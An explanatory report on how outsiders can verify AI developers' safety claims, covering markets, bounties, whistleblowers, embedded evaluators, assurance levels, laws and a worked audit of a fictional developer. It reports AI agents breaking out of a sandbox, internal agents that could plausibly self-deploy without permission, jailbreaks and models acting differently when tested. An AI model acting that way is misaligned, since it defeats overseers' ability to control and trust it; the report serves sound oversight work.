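In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that typically pay a dollar if a stated event happens. A contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability, and it can change within minutes. Unlike a share, a contract can be about a single safety claim.

Prediction markets are least accurate for very unlikely events. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI disaster happens this year costs one cent, and a trader is sure the true chance is one in 1,000. To bet against the disaster, the trader has to tie up 99 cents for a year to earn one cent. A savings account may well pay more, so the trader has little reason to correct the price. Traders also have little reason to bet on a disaster so bad that nobody could collect the winnings.

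Someone also has to decide which bets won. Nobody could settle a bet on "Will OpenAI have delivered the promised 20 percent by July 2027?" without the company's compute records. Some employees may already know the answer, and their bets could make the price more accurate, but they would be trading on confidential information. A developer could also bet on itself to keep the price reassuring, which would cost little in a small market.

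### Rewards for finding flaws

A company can uncover hidden problems by paying anyone who finds a new way around its safeguards. How much an unclaimed reward reveals depends heavily on its size. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 before its release. If OpenAI offered $100,000 for another one and nobody claimed it for a year, that would be decent evidence that the safeguards had improved. An unclaimed $100 reward would be weaker evidence, because experts might not have thought it worth their time.

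Outsiders can attack a public chatbot, but they can't see whether a monitor is running on a company's internal tests or whether a safety team received its chips. A public reward would therefore not have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before July 2026.

### Incident reports

Incident reports come too late to prevent the incidents they describe, and a developer has little to lose by writing one unless a law attaches a penalty. For rare catastrophes, the reports are most useful when they describe near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe, but it showed that a sandbox could fail while nobody was watching.

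The number of incident reports is hard to interpret. A developer that monitors more of its agents will notice more incidents, so a long list can be a sign of care. A short list doesn't necessarily mean that incidents are rare. If a company monitors 1,000 test runs and sees no break-in, the chance of one could still be as high as 0.3 percent per run, because at that rate there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none (0.997^1000). A company that performs 10,000 such runs a year could then expect 30 break-ins.

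### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can report a shortfall they have seen from the inside. The CFTC found that in 2018 the finance chief of Tether and Bitfinex was privately calling Bitfinex's trouble in getting its money out a "liquidity crisis". Yet USDT closed less than two cents from a dollar every day from 19 January to 14 October that year. An employee who spoke up that summer could have warned holders months before the price moved that far.

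Employees can lose their jobs for speaking up, so some regulators offer a reward. CFTC (2021) puts the reward at 10 to 30 percent of the money the regulator collects in sanctions. For Tether's $41 million penalty, that would have been between $4.1 million and $12.3 million. But whistleblowers get this reward only if the company breaks a law and is fined, and an AI developer could exaggerate its safety budget in a blog post without breaking a law or being fined. The reward can also take a long time. The CFTC issued its order almost three years after the last day covered by its count of Tether's shortfalls.

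Insiders who talk to journalists can reveal a shortfall faster. Within a year of OpenAI's promise, six people told Fortune that its Superalignment team had been short of compute, although the team no longer existed by then. They could not say exactly how far short the company was, because the promised 20 percent had no clear definition.

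## Who checks AI developers, and what may they see and publish?

Small nonprofit research groups do most of the deeper outside checking of AI developers, by invitation. The developer decides what they may see and can remove confidential material from what they publish. The laws on advanced AI passed by California, New York and the European Union deal mainly with what developers must disclose, and none requires a full audit of the company.

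Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it. They also don't examine the procedures around the model, including whether the monitors cover every use. Apollo Research therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as staff. It does this kind of work itself, testing whether AI models scheme against their developers, so it has an interest in the answer, but the break-in at Hugging Face supports its argument.

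### Four arrangements

| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Scope | Payment | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Best internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI | Risk from AI agents inside the companies | Donors fund METR | Companies approved each non-public fact, but not the report; they could leave silently |
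| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August | Two days on site, then two return visits; no use of the main model involved | Seven questions about one week in July | OpenAI supplied model use worth about $400,000 | OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic, from August | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff have | METR's risk assessments and its reviews of Anthropic's reports | No fee; free model use | No veto; Anthropic can redact set categories |
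| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, records and staff | A separate topic for each assessor | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

In the first arrangement, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report that no company could veto. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small deployments of themselves without permission, but could not have made those deployments very hard to shut down.

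Any company could withdraw before approving its facts, and METR would not have mentioned that it had withdrawn. Readers who see four companies named can't tell whether a fifth withdrew after a bad private report. The audit regulator's staff made the same complaint about crypto firms that could choose whether to publish their reserve reports.

METR also says its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Evaluators are rarely this frank, and METR stands by its conclusions. But even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be polite in close cases if it needs the companies to invite it back.

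The second arrangement, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, was closer to what accountants call agreed-upon procedures than to an audit. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, could answer only an agreed list of questions about the period from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's agents had misbehaved before then. They couldn't query the research model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in, to read the records.

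### What Anthropic let METR publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

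A report three weeks later showed how much that power matters. METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews.

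Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The stated purpose was to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

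Readers of this report are better off than the people who read about Tether's reserves in 2017, because they know that something is missing. But they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed the danger from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates some criticism, though a finding that gave it reason to delay a profitable release would be a harder test.

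### OpenAI's narrower version

In September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought the terms fell short.

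Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, since one of these models was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a similar problem, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report, but not the public.

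Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives six Apollo evaluators four months to look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. That protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, but also gives it some control over what its staff can reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

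METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work more like consulting than outside checking.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

All of these groups call their reports independent assessments, but the access they rely on varies widely. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves. Their audits would cover whole companies, including internal use of models, information security and how managers make safety decisions.

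| Level | What the auditor examines | Reliance on the company | Deception the audit can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Heavy | Little; a false record could pass |
| AAL-2 | Systems and company-wide risks, with more non-public information | Lower; the auditor checks more of the company's statements | Claims that conflict with the records and interviews |
| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Low; the auditor takes few assumptions for granted | Much more, but not every well-organised deception |
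| AAL-4 | The same full range | Lowest | Any deception large enough to matter |

According to Brundage and colleagues, only the top level can rule out all significant deception. The entries for the lower levels follow from how much the auditor has to take on trust.

Suppose a developer claims that a monitor watches all its capability tests. At AAL-1, an auditor might try out the monitor and accept the company's list of tests. At AAL-2, the auditor would also interview the staff who run the tests and ask for internal records, and would probably notice a test that somebody forgot to list. But if managers had deleted a test from every record and told staff to keep quiet about it, the auditor might still miss it. To detect this kind of concealment, the auditor would need evidence that the company can't alter.

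Getting that kind of evidence is the main obstacle to the top two levels, which Brundage and colleagues consider neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet. Signed records from secure chips could supply some of it, but the published prototype handled only a small model, and the records cover only the chips the auditor knows about. Even with perfect records, the auditor would still have to deal with models that behave differently when they detect a test. Organisationally, auditors would need many more people, and far more access than any developer has yet given them.

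In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a baseline for advanced AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic since then did not audit the whole company, but it has probably gone beyond AAL-1 on the questions it covered, because METR's staff saw extensive non-public data and studied the company as well as its models.

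Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, which is a reason for some caution about its recommendations. The levels are mostly useful for showing what an audit can't do.

### When findings expire

An audit of a bank balance stays correct for the date it covers, but Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that a finding about them can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

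Under this rule, the UK AI Security Institute would have listed GPT-5.5's exact safeguards as an assumption behind its jailbreak finding, and the finding would have lapsed when OpenAI changed them. A favourable finding would lapse too, so OpenAI couldn't keep citing a good result for software it no longer used.

Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance in depth at intervals, and again after a new release or a serious incident. Automated checks would monitor settings that can change overnight. But the rule works only if someone notices the change, and a developer that quietly switches off a filter has no reason to announce that its favorable audit no longer applies.

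### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Anthropic's other main arrangement is with Accenture, a large consulting firm. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more than any other customer does. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

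The best evidence on this question comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

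The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys again to check the auditors' readings.
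- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they made up numbers that would pass.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The more honest audits also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions varied between readings), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

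The trial is strong evidence that auditors shade their findings when the client chooses and pays them and nobody checks their work. The researchers made the changes together, so the trial doesn't show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors centrally without repeating their measurements might have achieved much less.

How far this transfers to AI depends on what the auditor is checking. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and get a similar number, and a second evaluator could likewise recount the chips a safety team used or rerun a test on the same model. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, so there would be no agreed answer to use in awarding a bonus for accuracy.

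Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a few companies build the most advanced models and only a few groups can examine them. Assigning auditors at random would mean little if METR were one of only three candidates. Gujarat's auditors also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, while METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic lets it.

The trial also didn't test auditors who depend on their clients for access but not for money. METR takes no fee from Anthropic and has little need for one, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it can't do this work if companies stop inviting it. A central fund would remove the problem with Accenture, but it wouldn't solve METR's unless a law also gave evaluators a right of access. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on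 how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering funding, access and independence.

### What laws and pledges require

A developer can have duties to publish information, to be truthful in what it publishes, and to let someone check. Current laws are strongest on the duty to publish.

| Law | Duty to publish | Duty to be truthful | Duty to accept outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | None, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
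| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | None |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Mostly reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Fines for giving the regulator incorrect or misleading information | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue and build very large models. They must follow the frameworks they publish, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The rule against false statements does not cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

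The Act does not require companies to report a safety budget. It also lets a company report that it used no outside evaluators, as long as that is true. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the Act.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally allows 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and sets a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

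The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter goes further than either state law on two points.

It asks a signatory's management to make sure that those responsible for managing risk have appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a rule on safety budgets. It sets no amount, so a developer that gave safety 1 percent of its compute could argue that this was appropriate. But it gives a regulator a reason to ask for the figure and an explanation.

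The Code also asks signatories to have their models assessed by qualified, independent outside evaluators. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty in their own assessment. These evaluations cover models, so they would not by themselves show whether a safety team received its chips.

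One document can address several of these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the framework that California's law requires, and it also covers the company's obligations in Europe.

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Because of the word "or", a company could keep the pledge by letting one group test one model for six weeks. OpenAI presents its November pilot as meeting the Accord. Mowshowitz considers that plausible but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's separate promise.

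A company with both of those duties could publish only true statements and still leave readers badly informed. It could say, as OpenAI did, that it monitors all its "standard" coding agents. An auditor with access could ask which agents were not standard.

### Objections to outside audits

Companies have good reasons for secrecy. Details of how a model was trained could help competitors, and a list of weak safeguards could help attackers. Evaluators can also leak or lose information. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

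Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. A developer could let a few auditors read its most sensitive files on site, and give the full report to its board or a regulator while publishing a shorter one. This works well if readers trust the auditor. METR's November report shows the drawback, since the public received the conclusion without most of the best evidence.

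Audits also cost money. Investigating the seven questions about one week of OpenAI's agents took about $400,000 worth of model use, not counting salaries. The largest developers can afford this. Even Anthropic's $1 billion for work with Accenture is less than 0.2 percent of the $567 billion it may spend on compute. The cost would be a much larger burden for a small company, which is a good argument for limits like California's revenue threshold.

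The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. METR appears in all four arrangements in the first table, and it could spare only about two and a half people for its eleven weeks at Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also pointed out that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. If a law required full audits of every large developer next month, companies might have to hire whoever was available.

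However, some of the work doesn't need rare skills. An ordinary audit firm could check whether a safety team received the chips it was promised, and leave specialists to study deceptive models. Brundage and colleagues also propose accreditation for auditors and a body to oversee them, modelled on the PCAOB. A new requirement could start with the simpler claims and expand as the number of auditors grows.

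The strongest objection is that an audit may give false comfort. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. Gyges thinks that presenting METR as comparable to a bank supervisor could even help Anthropic avoid real oversight.

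Gyges is right that METR can only publish and lacks a bank supervisor's authority to order changes. But the conclusion that METR's presence is worthless seems too strong, because without it nobody outside Anthropic could have said that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold. Whether the public is better informed depends on how the companies and the press describe the work. Customers who hear that "independent auditors" checked a model may imagine something like a financial statement audit, as many people did with stablecoin reserve reports.

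Evaluators could make their reports clearer by stating on the first page which assurance level they reached, what the company refused to show, and whether redactions affected the conclusions. Transluce plans to document its conditions at OpenAI under a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators could also refuse terms like those of METR's first pilot, which let a company withdraw silently. METR has called for clearer standards on what future assessments should disclose.

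## How would an audit of safety resources work, step by step?

An audit of safety resources would compare a developer's claims with its chips, job records and running models, mostly by methods that financial auditors already use. The illustration below takes a fictional developer, Larch, through an audit of January to March. All of Larch's figures are invented. It makes three claims about the quarter:

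- 15 percent of its research compute went to safety.
- It tested every model before deploying it.
- Monitors watched all its internal agents.

In this example, the auditor is independent of Larch, starts work in January, and can read its records, visit its data centres and interview its staff.

### Step 1: Put the terms in writing

Before the auditor looks at any records, it and Larch write down what the claims mean:

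- Research compute is all chip time in the quarter except idle time and time spent serving customers.
- Safety research is work whose main purpose is to find, reduce or control dangerous behaviour or misuse. Running the monitors doesn't count.
- A deployment is the first use of a model by anyone outside the team that built it, including other staff.
- An agent is monitored if a monitor could read its actions and alert someone for the whole of its run.

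Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria instead of only checking against the ones a company picked. So Larch can suggest definitions, but the auditor decides on the final ones and publishes them.

Larch also needs one unit to measure computing power across several generations of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates AI companies' computing power, converts every chip into H100s by comparing their rated speeds for 8-bit operations. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips counts as 2.53 H100s.

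The terms also have to specify whose chips count. Cloud companies run some developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that including or excluding those chips can change an estimate by 10 to 25 percent. Larch counts only chips that it controls and that were installed during the quarter, so it excludes chips on order. By contrast, the CFTC found that Tether sometimes included in its reserves wire transfers it had not yet received.

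### Step 2: Build a complete list

In April, Larch gives the auditor a list of its jobs and running models, which accounts for 100 million H100-hours. The list could be incomplete even if every line is accurate. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, warns that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to start from a source that would include them. For example, an auditor can look through a company's later payments to find purchases it left out of its accounts. For Larch, that means payments to cloud companies and electricity suppliers.

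The auditor also writes to the cloud companies, much as a financial auditor writes to a client's banks. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses what to ask, and sends the request and receives the reply directly, so that the client can't alter either. According to the standard, a blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance itself, may give better evidence than a form that asks the bank to agree with a figure. The auditor can therefore ask each cloud company how many chip-hours it billed to Larch, and whether Larch had promised or sublet any of them to someone else. The auditor should also consider the cloud company's motives, since a supplier that shares revenue with Larch isn't neutral.

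The auditor needs to visit Larch's own data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests checking the serial numbers of a random sample of chips on site. It also describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly put out dummy servers with serial-number stickers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. So the auditor should both read the labels and check that the machines work.

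Next, the auditor reconciles the totals. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that cloud companies estimate how much compute each customer used, which it calls "compute accounting", and separately work out what the compute was for. Avellar and Grunewald would have a cloud company add up each customer's jobs and compare the sum with the hours it billed. Larch's auditor does the same for the whole company and finds bills and meter readings for 110 million H100-hours, 10 million more than the list shows.

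| Use, in millions of H100-hours | Larch's list | After reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 52 | 52 |
| Research that Larch calls safety | 6 | 6 |
| Other research | 34 | 44 |
| Idle or under repair | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 110 |

The missing hours come from a cluster that one team rented with its own budget, ran with separate scheduling software, and used to train new models. Including those hours raises research compute from 40 million hours to 50 million and lowers safety's share from 15 percent to 12 percent, although nothing Larch said about its safety jobs has turned out to be wrong.

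Larch could have avoided part of this work by promising an amount instead of a percentage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule requiring certain work is easier to verify than a rule forbidding something, because the checker only has to examine the work the company declares. The auditor could have confirmed a promise of 6 million H100-hours by looking only at the safety jobs. To check a percentage, or a claim about "all" agents, the auditor needs the complete list.

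Chip-hours are a better unit for the ledger than the number of calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that an operator declares as 10^25 operations when the chips did 1.5 times as many, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Recording chip-hours avoids that confusion, but it doesn't show how much of the chips' capacity was in use, which Baker and colleagues put at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent. The auditor should record that share for each job as well.

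Public estimates would be too rough to find Larch's missing cluster. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power once from its electrical capacity and once from its cloud spending. The two results were close for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100 equivalents, but for the end of 2024 they were 384,000 and 506,000.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone, even exact ones, put only a weak limit on how much computation a determined cheater could hide. The auditor can use them to confirm that a cluster was running, but needs the job records to find out what it did.

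### Step 3: Draw dates and workloads at random

The auditor takes a fingerprint of Larch's list of jobs before sampling from it, so that Larch can't edit the list undetected once it knows which jobs the auditor picked.

Checks on random dates are likely to catch a common problem. Accountants found nothing wrong on the date that Tether chose, but Tether was short of cash on 573 of 791 days. A check on one random date would have had a 72 percent chance (573/791) of exposing a shortfall, and checks on three independent random dates would have had about a 98 percent chance (1 − (218/791)^3).

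Catching rarer problems takes many more dates. If a share *q* of days is bad, *n* random dates include at least one bad day with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If Larch's monitors failed on 5 percent of days, three random dates would have only a 14 percent chance of including a failure, and the auditor would need 59 dates for a 95 percent chance. The quarter has only 90 days, so the auditor may as well check all 90 when a computer logs the data.

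Visits are more useful on random dates. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* tells auditors to be unpredictable, for instance by working unannounced or testing smaller items than usual. Older PCAOB guidance also suggests surprise cash counts where there is a risk of fraud. Larch's auditor makes three unannounced visits to check which agents are running and whether a monitor is reading their actions.

To check the monitoring claim, the auditor can use software to compare every agent job on the list with the monitor's log. But a log entry might be wrong, so the auditor also draws 300 jobs by employees' agents, examines each closely, and finds that all 300 had a working monitor.

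If all 300 sampled jobs had a monitor, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the listed jobs lacked one, but not that every job had one. If the true share of unmonitored jobs is *p*, the probability that a sample of 300 includes none of them is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* when all *n* sampled jobs had a monitor.

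The limit applies only to jobs on the list. Suppose 5 percent of all agent jobs are missing from it and none of those had a monitor. The upper limit for all jobs is then 5% + 95% × 1%, or about 6 percent. Drawing 3,000 jobs instead of 300 would lower it only to 5.1 percent. Once the sample is a reasonable size, the auditor gains more by searching for missing jobs than by examining more of the listed ones.

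Missing records weaken the result too. If Larch couldn't produce the monitor's log for five of the 300 jobs, a cautious auditor would count those five as unmonitored. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor considers whether doing so would change the conclusion. Here it would, because the upper limit would rise to about 3.5 percent.

A single sample could also miss the riskiest work. If capability tests make up 1 percent of Larch's agent jobs, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The auditor therefore draws another 300 jobs from the capability tests alone. Of these, 27 (9 percent) ran without a monitor, so the claim about all internal agents is false.

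### Step 4: Decide which jobs were safety research

Larch says 6 million H100-hours went to safety research. The auditor samples 200 jobs from those hours, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours. The auditor also samples 300 jobs from the other 44 million hours of research, since staff may have filed some safety work there by mistake.

It shuffles all 500 jobs and gives them to two raters who know the field. The raters read the code, the project plan and the results for each job, and apply the definition from step 1. They don't see how Larch labelled a job or what the other rater decided.

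Of the 200 jobs that Larch called safety, both raters accept 164 and both reject 24. They disagree on 12, six in each direction. They therefore agree on 94 percent, which sounds better than it is, because two raters who each accepted 85 percent of jobs at random would agree 74.5 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.76

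A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The definition seems to work fairly well at 0.76, but at 0.3 the auditor would have to report that the terms were too vague to support any percentage.

A third rater settles the 12 disputed jobs and accepts six. This brings the total to 170 accepted jobs out of 200, or 85 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Most of the rejected jobs improved the tone of Larch's chatbot.

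None of the 300 other jobs qualifies as safety research. By the rule of three, up to 1 percent of those 44 million hours could still be safety work.

| | Safety research, millions of H100-hours | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's claim | 6.0 of 40 | 15% |
| With the missing cluster | 6.0 of 50 | 12% |
| Best estimate after rating | 5.1 of 50 | 10.2% |
| Every doubt in Larch's favour | 5.8 of 50 | 11.7% |

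The auditor can't say exactly what the share was, but it can be confident that it was below 15 percent.

### Step 5: Match the tests to the deployed models

The auditor takes its list of deployed models from the files Larch's servers loaded, because Larch's announcements would leave out models that only staff use. Larch made 14 deployments in the quarter, few enough for the auditor to check every one.

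For each, the auditor compares the fingerprints of the weights, system prompt and filters in the test report with those on the servers. It also compares the date when the tests ended with the date of first use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware that could verify such things automatically, but Larch doesn't have any, so the auditor checks by hand.

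Twelve deployments pass and two fail. Larch gave one of the two a web browser after the tests, so customers used a system that Larch had not tested. The other was an internal model that staff had used for eleven days before the tests finished. Larch objects that it meant only releases to customers, but it had agreed in January that use by other staff would count.

### Step 6: Ask for the chips

The ledger shows how much compute safety researchers used but not whether they could get it when they needed it, so the auditor also reads their requests for compute. The researchers made 60 requests during the quarter. Larch met 45 on time, met nine late and refused six. Most of the late and refused requests came in the weeks before a big model release in March.

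The auditor also tests this directly. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar test for export officials, who could check whether a buyer still has its chips by demanding some back at short notice. Larch's auditor picks a project that is waiting for compute and asks Larch to provide the project with 2,000 H100s for a day, starting within 48 hours. The auditor does this five times. The researchers run their real experiments on the chips, so the test also shows whether the chips work.

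Four of the dates are random, and the auditor sets the fifth for the week before the March release, when Larch's other teams want chips most. Checks on random dates measure ordinary conditions, so they would have missed the risk in USDC's deposit at Silicon Valley Bank. Bank regulators use stress tests for the same reason, to estimate what would happen to a bank in a severe recession.

Larch delivers on time on the four random dates. Before the release it takes nine days.

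Five requests are too few to estimate how often Larch fails. Even if it had met all five, its failure rate could still have been as high as 45 percent (the 95 percent upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/5)). But the auditor can learn a good deal from one failure at the worst moment, especially when the written requests show the same pattern.

The auditor can examine other bad scenarios on paper, such as which teams would lose their chips first if Larch's largest cloud supplier had an outage. If the safety team would, its compute is not really set aside for it.

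### Step 7: Check what changed after the audit date

The quarter ends on 31 March, and the auditor plans to publish on 15 May. On 6 April, Larch moves 40 percent of the safety team's chips to a new training run.

In financial audits, the PCAOB's *AS 2801* separates two kinds of events after the accounting date: those that reveal something about conditions on that date and those that create new conditions. If a customer goes bankrupt in April after a long decline, its debt to the company was probably already doubtful in March, and the company should correct its March accounts. If a fire ruins the customer in April, the company leaves its March figures unchanged, though it may have to disclose the loss.

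So the auditor needs to know when Larch decided to move the chips. Minutes from 20 March show that managers had already promised them to the training run. The hours the safety team had used by 31 March don't change, but the auditor can't describe those chips as free for safety work on that date. If Larch had moved the chips because of a data centre fire in April, they would have been free in March, and the auditor would only need to mention the change.

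The standard also tells auditors to do these checks close to the date of their report. They should question managers, read recent minutes and get a signed letter from senior executives about later events. Executives could still lie in the letter, but signing it makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody asked.

### Step 8: Report the scope, the exceptions and the expiry date

Larch gets a week to correct factual errors in the draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies do this, as long as they can't influence the conclusions. The published report puts the results next to the claims.

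| Claim | Finding | When the finding lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent of research compute went to safety | About 10 percent, and almost certainly under 12 | It doesn't, because it describes a past quarter |
| Larch tested every model before deployment | True of 12 deployments out of 14 | For each model, when Larch changes its weights, prompt, filters or tools |
| Monitors watched all internal agents | No gaps in 300 jobs by employees' agents; gaps in about 9 percent of capability tests | When Larch changes the monitor or adds a new kind of agent, and on 30 June at the latest |

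The report also lists what the auditor asked for and didn't get, any chip-hours the auditor couldn't explain, and the nine days the safety team waited for late chips before the March release. A reader who sees only "10 percent" wouldn't know about that delay, which came when the team probably needed the chips most.

### How could Larch game the next audit?

Larch now knows the method and could prepare for it. It could give the safety team many chips in the last two weeks of the quarter, when other teams have finished with them. This would raise the quarterly total but do little for research that needed the chips in February, so the auditor should publish weekly figures. Larch could also book chips for safety jobs that barely use them, which is why the auditor records how busy the chips were.

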